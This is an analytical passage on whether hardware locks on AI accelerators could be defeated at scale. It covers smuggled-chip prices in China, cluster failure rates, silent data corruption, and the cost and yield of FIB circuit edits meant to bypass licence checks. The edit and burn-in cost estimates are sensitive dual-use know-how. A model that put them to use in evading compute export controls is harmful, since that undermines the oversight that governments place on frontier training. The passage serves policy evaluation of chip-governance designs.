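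Thubron reports that Beijing urged companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, so poor sales of the H20 would not show that buyers found it too slow. Most of the demand for old and improvised hardware seems to come from companies running models, which takes fewer chips working together than training them does.

### The attacker's other options

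Buyers in China are the best documented of the buyers that export controls have cut off. In 2026, instead of a circumvented chip, they could use smuggled Nvidia chips with no lock, rented computing power or Chinese accelerators.

Smuggled chips became much more expensive during 2026. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April, put an eight-chip B300 server at about 7 million yuan, up from 4 million in late 2025. By November, traders in Shenzhen were quoting a Washington Post reporter $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), relaying South China Morning Post reporting, gave about 22 million yuan in early December.

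These prices let us estimate how good an attack on a governed chip would need to be. Suppose smugglers could buy ordinary B300s or a locked version at the same American price, and unlocking cost $1,000 a chip. The most a buyer would pay for a locked chip is the price of an ordinary smuggled one, reduced by the share of useful output lost in the attack, minus the $1,000. The last column of the table shows the share of output that must remain, after losses from yield, speed and running time, for the smuggler to recover the American price.

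| Date | B300 server in China | Same server in the US | Output that must remain | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | $500,000 | 86% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 56% | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 37% | Thubron |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 15–20% | Tom's Hardware |
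| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 26–40% | Freedom Bunker |

The attack in the worked example keeps 73 percent of the output. At late 2025 prices, the lock would still have ended the trade, because a smuggler who bought the locked chip for $62,500 could have sold it for only about $53,000. At later prices, it would only have reduced the profits. In April 2026 the smuggler would have paid about $69,000 and could have sold the chip for $90,000. In December the resale value would have been about $272,000, against an American price of $96,000 to $150,000.

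These percentages are rough, and they favour the attacker because they leave out the cost of smuggling. Traders' quotes are not completed sales, and people familiar with the trade warned that many of the online sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The American prices also differ by a factor of three, partly because server makers sell different configurations.

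The supply of smuggled chips is limited. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes one company's offer of 80 servers, or 640 chips, to Russian buyers. Investigators could not confirm that the company had shipped any restricted Nvidia chips. An attacker would need more than three such shipments to match the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used, although each B300 is much faster. One trader quoted by Hindustan Times expected existing stock to run out within two or three months. If unlocked chips ran out, they would no longer cap the price of circumvented ones, and attackers might accept far greater losses of performance.

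Renting is much cheaper for anyone who is allowed to do it. Freedom Bunker cites an American rate of $7.19 an hour for one B300 in late November, so the $3 million price of a server in China would be enough to rent an equivalent one in the United States for about six years. At that rate, the 2.75 million chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 run would cost about $20 million, even if a B300 did no more work in an hour than an H800. Buying 2,048 circumvented chips at the example price of $42,500 would cost about $87 million, although the owner could reuse them.

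Renting advanced chips overseas became much harder for Chinese companies in November. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centers to get American government approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times. Nvidia had already begun to act. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. Renting inside China is still possible but expensive. In April a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, and about three years of rent at that rate would buy the server. Freedom Bunker reported that a Shenzhen reseller had no B300s left to sell or rent by December.

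Chinese accelerators are harder to price because reports on the shortage quote street prices for Nvidia's servers but not for Huawei's, so the available evidence is what buyers do. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported in April that some of China's largest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model was seen as a sign that the chips could perform very well. It also reported that Nvidia's chief executive had argued that China's abundant green energy would let its AI companies get by with a larger number of less efficient chips. Freedom Bunker says the largest companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei, Enflame and T-Head.

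Other buyers are still paying several times the American price for Nvidia hardware. Some depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would have to rewrite their software to switch. According to Tom's Hardware, other chips can run models as well or better, but training a frontier model takes thousands of B300s. A company that can use other chips would compare a circumvented Nvidia chip with a Huawei one, and might reject it if it were even slightly slow. A company that needs Nvidia chips might accept one that had lost half its speed.

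There is also a lawful supply, but it depends on politics. According to The Insider's *В Китае открыто продают запрещенные к экспорту в Китай чипы Nvidia*, which summarises the Washington Post, the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026. Reuters reported in April that both governments had approved H200 exports but that none had shipped, because the governments disagreed about the conditions of sale.

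The second premise is therefore too strong. Circumvented chips are useful to an attacker if they provide computing more cheaply than the next option the attacker can use, even if they run well below full speed. A trader described this limit to the Washington Post, saying that prices rise when supply tightens but that beyond a certain point very few people buy.

Slowed chips make training take longer as well as raising its price. With a fixed number of chips, running at half speed would stretch a run like DeepSeek-V3's from 56 days to 112. The delay matters most to a developer racing to match the frontier.

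Other controls on AI chips also affect what a slowed chip is worth. Reuters's sources blamed April's price rise partly on a crackdown on smuggling, and Freedom Bunker links the higher cost of smuggling since November to the rule on overseas rentals. Both measures raised the price of the alternatives, so a circumvented chip could be slower or less reliable and still be a better deal for a buyer. A regulator who closes the other routes therefore needs a lock that does more damage to the chip when someone breaks it.

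## Running for weeks without failure

The argument from scale also requires circumvented chips to run for weeks without manual intervention. DeepSeek-V3's training lasted eight weeks, and a chip that passes a one-day test may still fail within that time.

### How one chip holds up thousands

In synchronous training, the chips divide the model and its training text among themselves and work in steps. In each step, every chip calculates how its share of the parameters should change to reduce the model's errors. The chips then combine their results over the network, apply the update and begin the next step together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of about 20 seconds on Meta's clusters.

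If a chip fails partway through a step, the others can't combine their results, so they wait. The communication software usually needs a complete list of participants when it starts, so the operator can't drop the failed chip and continue. The operator has to replace the server, reconnect all the chips and reload the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The cluster then repeats everything it did after that checkpoint.

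A straggler is a chip that slows down without failing. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that a single straggler can slow thousands of other GPUs, which have to wait for it at the end of each step, and that it is hard to spot because it still works. Slowdowns also tend to last. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, or more than 200 steps of 20 seconds each.

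An attack that damages chips unevenly therefore slows synchronous training by more than the average damage to the chips. Suppose it leaves 10,000 chips at 90 percent of rated speed on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The slowest chip, and therefore the cluster, would run at about 78 percent of rated speed. If the attacker discarded the slowest 2 percent of chips, the cluster would run at about 84 percent. For synchronous training, the cost formula should use the speed of the slowest chip the attacker keeps.

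Large operators have good tools for finding such chips. Salpekar and colleagues describe software that collects timing data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and looks for GPUs that are consistently last to join the exchange of results. When the team deliberately made training jobs hang about 1,500 times, the software identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases.

### How often large clusters stop

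If one chip interrupts a job once every $M$ hours on average, and failures are independent, $N$ such chips interrupt it once every $M/N$ hours. *MCCL* gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one such link each would probably have its first failure in less than half an hour.

The best-known record comes from the training of Llama 3. Over 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the job, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. The Llama 3 paper attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 58.7 percent to GPUs. The GPU figure seems to rest on a misprint, because the paper lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the total, although 148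 is 35 percent of 419. The paper's counts add up to 419 and give a GPU share of 64 percent.

Automation handled nearly all of these interruptions. Meta's staff had to make a significant intervention only three times in the 54 days.

In newer figures from Salpekar and colleagues, a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or one every 2.6 hours for the whole job if each server holds eight GPUs. The job used twice as many chips as Llama 3 but was interrupted about as often, partly because Meta was isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. At 100,000 GPUs, however, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, while scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give one about every 50 minutes. Failures may therefore increase faster than the number of chips.

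Smaller clusters can be much less reliable for their size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. In *SIGMA* (2025), training jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators early in their service life ran for a median of 2.67 hours between failures. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours between failures gives a rough way to compare these clusters.

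| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | About 16,000 | 2.8 hours | 44,500 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta at the largest scale | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Smaller Meta job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | *TrainMover* |
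| Early-life accelerators | Over 1,440 | 2.67 hours | 3,800 | *SIGMA* |

Even among these ordinary clusters, the most reliable ran about 20 times as long between interruptions as the least reliable, after adjusting for the number of chips, although interruptions aren't counted the same way in every row.

### What a higher failure rate would cost

An operator has to decide how often to save a checkpoint. Let $\delta$ be the time it takes to save one, $\tau$ the time between checkpoints and $T$ the average time between interruptions. Saving takes up a share $\delta/\tau$ of the cluster's time. Each interruption destroys half an interval of work on average, which is a share $\tau/2T$. The total is smallest when $\tau = \sqrt{2\delta T}$, and the lost share is then

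$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{T}}.$$

John Young published this approximation in 1974. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and interruptions come every 2.8 hours, it is best to save about every 18 minutes, and the cluster loses about 11 percent of its time. If interruptions came ten times as often, or about every 17 minutes, the operator would save every six minutes and lose about 35 percent. These losses exclude restart time. Meta kept Llama 3's effective training time above 90 percent even with restarts, so saving a checkpoint probably paused the job for less than a minute.

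The table applies Llama 3's rate, and one ten times as high, to clusters of different sizes.

| Cluster | Time between interruptions at Llama 3's rate | Time lost | Time between interruptions at ten times that rate | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 chips (fine-tuning) | 12 days | 1% | 28 hours | 3% |
| 2,048 chips (DeepSeek-V3) | 22 hours | 4% | 2.2 hours | 12% |
| 16,000 chips (Llama 3) | 2.8 hours | 11% | 17 minutes | 35% |
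| 100,000 chips | 27 minutes | 27% | 2.7 minutes | Nearly all |

The approximation fails in the last case because it assumes that the time between interruptions is much longer than the time needed to save a checkpoint. A cluster that takes a minute to save its work and stops every 2.7 minutes would make almost no progress. Unreliable chips therefore hinder an attacker at the frontier far more than one repeating DeepSeek's run, who would lose only about another 8 percent of the cluster's time.

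The tenfold rate is an assumption. None of these studies of cluster reliability measured how often tampered accelerators fail, though chipmakers or government laboratories may have private figures. The closest real case is SIGMA's early-life hardware, which had a failure rate per chip about 12 times Llama 3's. An experiment to measure the rate for tampered chips would not be hard to design. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on defective ones that a cloud provider had taken out of service, and the same comparison could be made between modified and unmodified accelerators.

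An attack would also have to damage the GPUs badly to make interruptions ten times as common, because it wouldn't affect cables, software bugs or maintenance. GPUs caused 268 of Llama 3's 466 interruptions, so GPU failures would have to become nearly 17 times as common.

The one-minute checkpoint is another assumption, and it is too pessimistic for the best operators. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. An interruption then destroys very little work, but the operator still has to find the fault and restart. For failures that produced a clear error message, ByteDance needed about a minute to detect the failure and 2 to 15 minutes to locate the faulty machine.

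These delays would add up in a cluster that stops often. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3 to 5 percent of its time, or about five to eight minutes per interruption. A cluster that stopped every 17 minutes would lose between 28 and 47 percent of its time if each interruption took as long. The 35 percent estimate is therefore still reasonable with faster checkpoints, although most of the loss would come from restarts.

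### How an attacker could reduce the losses

If a few chips cause most of the failures, the attacker can discard them. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier research finding that a small proportion of servers caused most systematic (non-random) failures. Suppose an attack makes 5 percent of chips fail 181 times as often as normal and doesn't harm the rest. The cluster then has ten times as many failures. Discarding the bad 5 percent restores the normal failure rate and adds only about 5 percent to the cost of each working chip. If the attack instead makes every chip fail ten times as often, there are no weak chips to discard.

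The attacker could find the weak chips by burn-in, which means running chips hard for a while before relying on them. In the example, a weak chip fails about once every ten days and a normal one about once every five years. A three-week burn-in would expose about 87 percent of the weak chips and wrongly reject only about 1 percent of the good ones. Burn-in takes time but little labour.

Spare servers help with the failures that remain. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with eight GPUs each, with four more servers in reserve. The team had hardware problems almost every week, and each time they swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

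Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer over two and a half years and found that each GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time. If servers fail independently, all 256 servers in a DeepSeek-sized cluster would be working at once only 28 percent of the time. With five spares, a job would have the 256 servers it needs more than 99 percent of the time. If servers were unavailable ten times as often, the cluster would need about 24 spares, or 9 percent extra. Cui and colleagues projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra, even with ordinary GPUs.

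Spares cost an attacker more than they cost an honest operator. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. An attacker can hardly send a broken circumvented chip back to the manufacturer, and would have to buy a replacement, perhaps at grey-market prices, and unlock it too. When ByteDance can't quickly tell which machine in a group is faulty, it saves time by removing the whole group from the job. An attacker with few spare chips would find this harder.

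Fault-tolerant training keeps the rest of the cluster running when a chip fails. A Llama-sized cluster with ten times the normal failure rate would stop about as often as Meta expects a cluster of 100,000 healthy GPUs to, so Meta's work at that scale is a good guide to what the attacker could achieve. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that restarting the whole cluster at that scale would take about 10 minutes out of every 18, leaving 44 percent of the time for training. Their alternative is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica goes offline, and the others continue with less data in each step.

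The team tested this on about 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192, by deliberately shutting one replica down. The whole cluster stalled twice, when the replica failed and when it rejoined, for about three minutes in total. The other 11 replicas kept training during the rest of the recovery. With a failure every 18 minutes, this method would raise the effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. The team could run the full-scale test only once and briefly, but they found no significant loss of quality in experiments with small models on 256 GPUs.

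An attacker who could reproduce this system would recover much of the loss from a tenfold failure rate at Llama 3's scale. The system would not be enough for a cluster of 100,000 such chips, because there would be a failure about every two minutes, less time than the cluster takes to deal with each one.

Attackers might also put up with very poor reliability. *ReviveMoE* cites a finding that Meta spent 56 percent of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier language model, dealing with failures, but Meta still finished the model.

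Separate copies of a finished model can run independently. At ten times Llama 3's failure rate, a copy running on 16 chips would fail about once every 12 days. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. These attempts, called rollouts, can also run on many small groups of chips, and a failure loses only the attempts in progress. The chips that update the model from the results still have to work together, but there can be far fewer of them.

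*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives some support for this. Only 6.7 percent of model evaluation jobs on one cluster had errors, and none of the errors came from GPUs or the links between them. Those jobs were short, though, so the hardware had little time to fail. A group of circumvented chips that ran models for months would fail more often, but each failure would matter little.

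### Errors without a warning

Sometimes a faulty chip keeps running and produces wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed only 6 of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to it. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such errors could affect the training of Gemini, its large language model, every one to two weeks. In Meta's newer 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

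The largest published sample comes from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The errors recurred on the same GPUs, but not every time. When the team ran an identical small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong.

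Crashes are much easier to deal with than silent errors. A crash usually comes with an error message that points to a machine, which the operator can replace within minutes. A silent error produces no message, and it spreads to all the chips when they combine their results. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten ByteDance training runs that started from the same checkpoint. In six of them, a defective GPU made the model's error rate jump suddenly, each time at a different point. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

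Burn-in misses many of these chips. Among the cases ByteDance confirmed, tests before deployment found only 25 percent, and about 40 percent appeared around a year after the GPUs went into service. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues put the success rate of offline diagnostic tools at about 70 percent. The results vary because many of the faults appear only with particular kinds of calculation and numbers. Some GPUs gave a wrong answer on every replay of the calculation that had exposed them, and others did so about once in 100 million replays.

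A chip whose internal connections an attacker has changed could behave in the same way, working correctly on almost everything and failing only when certain signals arrive together or the chip is hot. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists aggressive changes to voltage and clock speed as a cause of silent errors, alongside ageing and hidden manufacturing defects. The closest research on altered circuits may be *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which used three million simulator-hours to simulate faults in the logic gates of a data-center GPU. Those faults represented defects, though, whereas an attacker would choose which circuits to change.

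Even a small share of bad chips would create a lot of work. Suppose an attack gives 100 of a cluster's 10,000 chips a silent fault. Tests that catch 70 percent of them would leave 30 in the cluster, and tests that catch 40 percent would leave 60. ByteDance found 13 in the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs running for five months.

Modified chips could also defeat one of the best ways to find silent errors, which is to run the same calculation on two groups of chips and compare the answers. This works because a defect rarely affects both groups in the same way. But if the attacker makes the same change to every chip, and it causes the same mistake on each, the wrong answers will match. The attacker could avoid this problem by keeping a few unmodified chips with valid licences as a reference.

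Training can tolerate some silent errors. *TrainSDC* tested software that kept results close to normal when errors were rare and prevented training from breaking down when they were frequent. Other research on their effects has been small in scale. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) studied models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU, so it can't show how dozens of faulty chips would affect a model hundreds of times larger.

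Lei and colleagues' system checks for errors during training and slows it by 0.86 percent. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, it compares a sum of the results with the same sum calculated another way from the inputs. This can catch a mistake even if every chip makes it. The system also compares calculations that training already does twice on the same chip, but this check would miss an altered circuit if it gave the same wrong answer both times. This could matter because Zheng and colleagues found that the circuits for complex mathematical functions failed more often than those for matrix multiplication.

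## Opening and editing chips

An owner who wants to defeat a lock inside a chip can attack the silicon. The first step is decapping, or removing the chip's packaging. The attacker can then probe the chip by placing fine needles on its wires to read signals or force a voltage onto them. Changing the wires takes a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine like an electron microscope that scans with ions instead of electrons. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson explains that the machine can image a chip with a weak beam and cut into it with a strong one. With the right gas in the chamber, the beam can also deposit new conductors and insulators.

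Chipmakers use these machines to correct wiring mistakes that automated checks miss. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a conference tutorial, describes FIB editing as an established but highly specialised laboratory technique. Engineers can test a fix on an edited sample before paying for new masks, the stencils that pattern a chip. *Effective Backside Circuit Edit Methods for CSP IC* reports a 10- to 20-fold saving in cost and time. Engineers need only a few edited samples, so the industry has had little reason to learn how to edit thousands of chips.

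### Reading a secret and changing a circuit

Many of the best-known physical attacks on chips only read data from them. In the 1990s, pirates opened the smartcards that satellite broadcasters gave their subscribers. These cards often shared one secret key, as Anderson explains, so a pirate who extracted it from one card could make any number of counterfeits. Breaking a bank card, by contrast, lets a thief steal from only one account. The pirate didn't need the opened card to keep working.

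Raspberry Pi ran a competition inviting people to break the security of the RP2350, a small microcontroller it sells. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) showed that they could read the chip's antifuse memory, which can hold the key that decrypts its firmware. The researchers removed the wiring above the memory and used the ion beam only as a microscope. They could damage the rest of the chip because they did not need it.

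A skilled attacker would need an estimated one to two weeks to develop the method on blank chips, then one to two days for each target. A focused ion beam (FIB) machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university will rent one out for about $200 an hour. The attacker would probably buy a few extra samples in case of accidents.

This was much cheaper than the earlier method of imaging each bit separately. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, calculated that the earlier method would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. Makers of antifuse memory had advertised it as almost impossible to read. Any estimate of an attack's cost assumes a particular method, and a better method can quickly make the estimate obsolete. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*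 (2025) notes that the tools for some hardware attacks are becoming more sophisticated and easier to get.

Each chip signs its reports with a private key, so extracting that key could help an attacker forge reports but not bypass a licence check that uses only a public key. Petrie's design hard-wires the public key into each security block, so the check doesn't depend on a secret. To run such a chip without a licence, the attacker has to change its circuits and keep the chip working. That is much harder than what Zonenberg and colleagues did, so their costs are a poor guide.

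### Why accelerators are harder to edit than smartcards

An accelerator is far bigger than the chips in most published attacks. Smartcard chips measure up to 25 square millimetres, according to Anderson, and the RP2350 measures 5.5. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors. The larger area gives the designer more places to put a lock and the attacker more to search, though it doesn't make any single edit harder.

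Before editing a chip, the attacker has to find the circuits to change by taking sample chips apart layer by layer and photographing each layer. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this across a whole chip made with a fairly advanced process. Attackers can rent the equipment and buy software that reconstructs circuits from the images, but Anderson considers skilled reverse engineers the scarce resource. Attackers need to find the circuits only once, however, if every chip of a type has the same layout.

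Accelerators also have much finer features than the RP2350, which is made on a 40-nanometre process with eight layers of metal wiring. Leading accelerators are made on processes with names like "5 nanometres" and have 15 or more layers. The names are only labels, but the finest wires on these chips repeat every few tens of nanometres. Petrie argues that features on processes below 7 nanometres are too small for the most common FIB tools, which use gallium ions.

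A commenter on the LessWrong forum, jonathan h, disagrees. He works for TamperSec, which develops protective enclosures for AI hardware. He says gallium beams can make edits as small as about 7 nanometres, and helium beams, which cost three to five times as much, can make edits as small as 1 or 2. He put the H100's smallest features at 9 to 12 nanometres, a figure he took from the chatbot Claude. He also named a newer manufacturing process than the one Nvidia used, but that mistake makes the chip sound harder to edit than it is, so it doesn't undermine his conclusion.

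However, operators can't safely make changes as small as the beam's finest spot. Anderson says FIBs have a useful resolution below 10 nanometres but deposit new material with a precision of a few tens of nanometres, which is about the distance between neighbouring wires on an accelerator. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that editing modern chips generally requires lower beam energies while keeping a fine resolution.

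Engineers have nevertheless edited advanced chips. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* describes an edit on a 7-nanometre process, after which the tested parts showed only a minor change in electrical behaviour. Small features therefore stop attackers with ordinary equipment but probably not a state with a good semiconductor laboratory. Even a minor change could matter at scale, because a slightly slower circuit can lower the chip's maximum stable clock speed, and the slowest chip limits the speed of synchronous training. The study covered only one device and doesn't establish how edited chips would behave after weeks at full load.

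Manufacturers usually mount large chips face down, which leaves the back of the silicon facing outwards, so the many layers of wiring don't protect the transistors from that side. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, describe the back as an emerging surface for physical attacks. Few chips have any protection there, according to jonathan h. Chipmakers' own engineers also work from the back, although *Effective Backside Circuit Edit Methods for CSP IC* describes this as more difficult than working from the front.

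Newer chips may block this route for a while because some manufacturers are moving the power wires to the back of the chip. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that thinning the silicon to reach the transistors would then destroy the power connections. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) adds that the main optical methods for finding faults will stop working on these chips. jonathan h guessed by May 2025 that the change might make attacks harder within two to six years.

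The same change makes legitimate debugging harder, so toolmakers have a strong commercial reason to overcome it. Thermo Fisher cites the problem in marketing a new FIB that addresses it. A governed chip's protection is fixed when it leaves the factory, but the chip stays in use for years while editing tools keep improving. Protection that depends on the limits of current equipment will therefore weaken as the chip ages.

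Packaging also makes an H100 harder to edit than a smartcard chip. An attacker can take the bare chip out of a smartcard and mount it on a test rig, but the H100's processor shares a silicon base with several stacks of memory, and thousands of fine connections run between them through that base. Removing the processor would break these connections, so the attacker has to work with the memory in place. Damaging a memory stack could ruin the chip even if the edit succeeded.

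Opening a chip from the back can also make it harder to cool. A smartcard uses a fraction of a watt, while an H100 uses 700 watts, and most of the processor's heat leaves through the back of the silicon. An attacker who comes in from that side has to thin or cut the surface that the cooling system presses against, then restore good contact across it. An uneven surface would create hot spots, and the chip might pass a short test but then fail or throttle itself under a heavy load, which is a serious problem for someone assembling a cluster.

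### What one edit would cost

Ansari and jonathan h reach opposite conclusions about the cost of editing chips in bulk. Ansari judges it prohibitive even for states, while jonathan h estimates that one edit probably costs less than $1,000. He assumes that renting a focused ion beam (FIB) system costs $100 to $350 an hour, that one modification takes less than an hour, and that the other preparation takes about a day for a single chip.

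Making one edit to each of 10,000 chips would take up to 10,000 machine-hours, which would cost $1 million to $3.5 million. Ten machines running day and night could do the work in six weeks.

Preparation would cost more. If each chip took a technician one day, 40 technicians would need a year to prepare 10,000 chips. The University of Washington charges $165 an hour for staff, so an eight-hour day there costs $1,320, more than the $1,000 estimate. An attacker with its own technicians would pay less and could probably prepare many chips at once. Even at the university's rates, the whole job would cost about $17 million, or 6 percent of the $300 million price of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each.

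If one edit were enough and nearly always worked, Ansari's conclusion would be wrong by a wide margin. A company could afford the editing, and the cost would be trivial for a state.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate, though. The day of preparation comes from Zonenberg and colleagues, who prepared a tiny chip that didn't have to survive. An accelerator would have to come through the process undamaged, go back under its cooling system and run at full power. The calculation leaves out the cost of that extra care and the share of chips that would survive.

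EAG (2020), a company that edits chips for customers, wrote that FIB tools are not entirely automated and that success depends critically on the operator's experience, for example in judging when the beam has cut through exactly the right layer. EAG has an interest in stressing its own expertise, but nobody in the trade expects every edit to succeed. An attacker making 10,000 identical edits would improve with practice and could automate some steps, so the prices of a service that handles a few unusual jobs at a time may overstate the attacker's cost.

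TamperSec also benefits if people believe that locks in the silicon are easy to edit, because its enclosures would stop an attacker from reaching the silicon. The estimate could still be right, and enclosures have had some success. Anderson recalls that he and his students spent five years on the IBM 4758, a security module for banks with a tamper-sensing membrane around its electronics, and found flaws in its software but never worked out how to attack its hardware.

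According to jonathan h, his figures were provisional, and a research project he was mentoring would calculate more accurate numbers for specific attacks. He hoped to publish them within two or three months. Until someone publishes tests on real accelerators, one successful edit could cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to several times jonathan h's figure. Even $10,000 would add only a third to the price of a $30,000 chip, so Ansari's conclusion has to depend on how many edits each chip needs and how often they fail.

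### How yield falls with many edits

A lock with one decisive circuit might need only one edit. Petrie's scattered security blocks would need thousands. If each edit succeeds with probability $p$, failures are independent and any failure ruins the chip, the share of chips that survive $n$ edits is

$$y = p^n.$$

When failures are rare, this is close to $e^{-n(1-p)}$, so it depends mainly on the expected number of failures per chip, $n(1-p)$. The table shows the share of chips that would still work.

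| Edits per chip | 99% success per edit | 99.9% success | 99.99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 37% |

If each chip needed ten edits, an attacker who ruined one edit in 100 would still end up with about 90 percent of the chips working. If each chip needed 1,000 edits, only about one chip in 23,000 would work. To keep 90 percent of those chips working, the attacker could ruin only about one edit in 10,000.

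No public source gives a success rate for edits on an accelerator. One failure in 10,000 would be remarkable for a technique that depends so much on the operator, though a state might get closer to it by building dedicated machines. Petrie also proposes ways to make editing riskier. The security circuits could sit beside the circuits they control, so that a small error breaks the chip. Each block could also contain spare copies of its counters, so that one edit would not disable it. If that doubled the number of edits from 1,000 to 2,000, the yield at 99.9 percent success per edit would fall from 37 to 14 percent.

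If each edit took an hour, making 1,000 edits to a single chip would occupy a machine for six weeks. Doing this to 10,000 chips would take 10 million machine-hours, or more than 1,100 machines running for a year. At university rental rates, this would cost $1 billion to $3.5 billion, at least the entire budget of Petrie's secret $1 billion project.

An attacker on this scale would buy machines rather than rent them. If an FIB costs $500,000, lasts five years and costs $50,000 a year to run, it would cost about $17 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours of work would add $17,000 to the cost of a chip, before operators' pay. With a 37 percent yield, each working chip would cost about $128,000, more than four times the original price of $30,000.

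An expensive attack can still be profitable when chips are scarce enough. On the same assumptions, buying B300s at about $96,000 each, the lowest American price reported in early December 2026, would bring the cost of each one that survived to about $307,000. Chinese grey-market sellers were asking about $375,000. The estimate excludes smuggling and wages, and it assumes a 99.9 percent success rate, which nobody has shown to be possible. At 99.8 percent, the cost would exceed $800,000 and the attack would lose money.

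The time per edit is as uncertain as the success rate. Much of the first hour on a chip would be spent loading it and aligning the beam, which the attacker would have to do only once or a few times per chip. If each further edit took a minute, 1,000 edits would take about 17 hours, and 20 machines could process 10,000 chips in about a year. Machine time would then no longer protect the chips, and the defender would have to rely almost entirely on a low yield.

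The yield formula is also pessimistic in some respects. Failures might cluster, because a badly prepared chip is likely to suffer several. If all the failures occurred in one tenth of the chips, the other 90 percent would survive no matter how many edits each needed.

A failed edit might not ruin the whole chip. Manufacturers routinely switch off faulty cores and sell the chips with the remaining cores working. An attacker could also accept a chip with some dead cores if software could avoid them. The attacker would then have slower chips rather than fewer chips, and attackers can often tolerate lower speed. How well this would work depends on what the security blocks control. Petrie suggests that some of them should control the switches that route data across the chip, because a failure there would affect more than one core.

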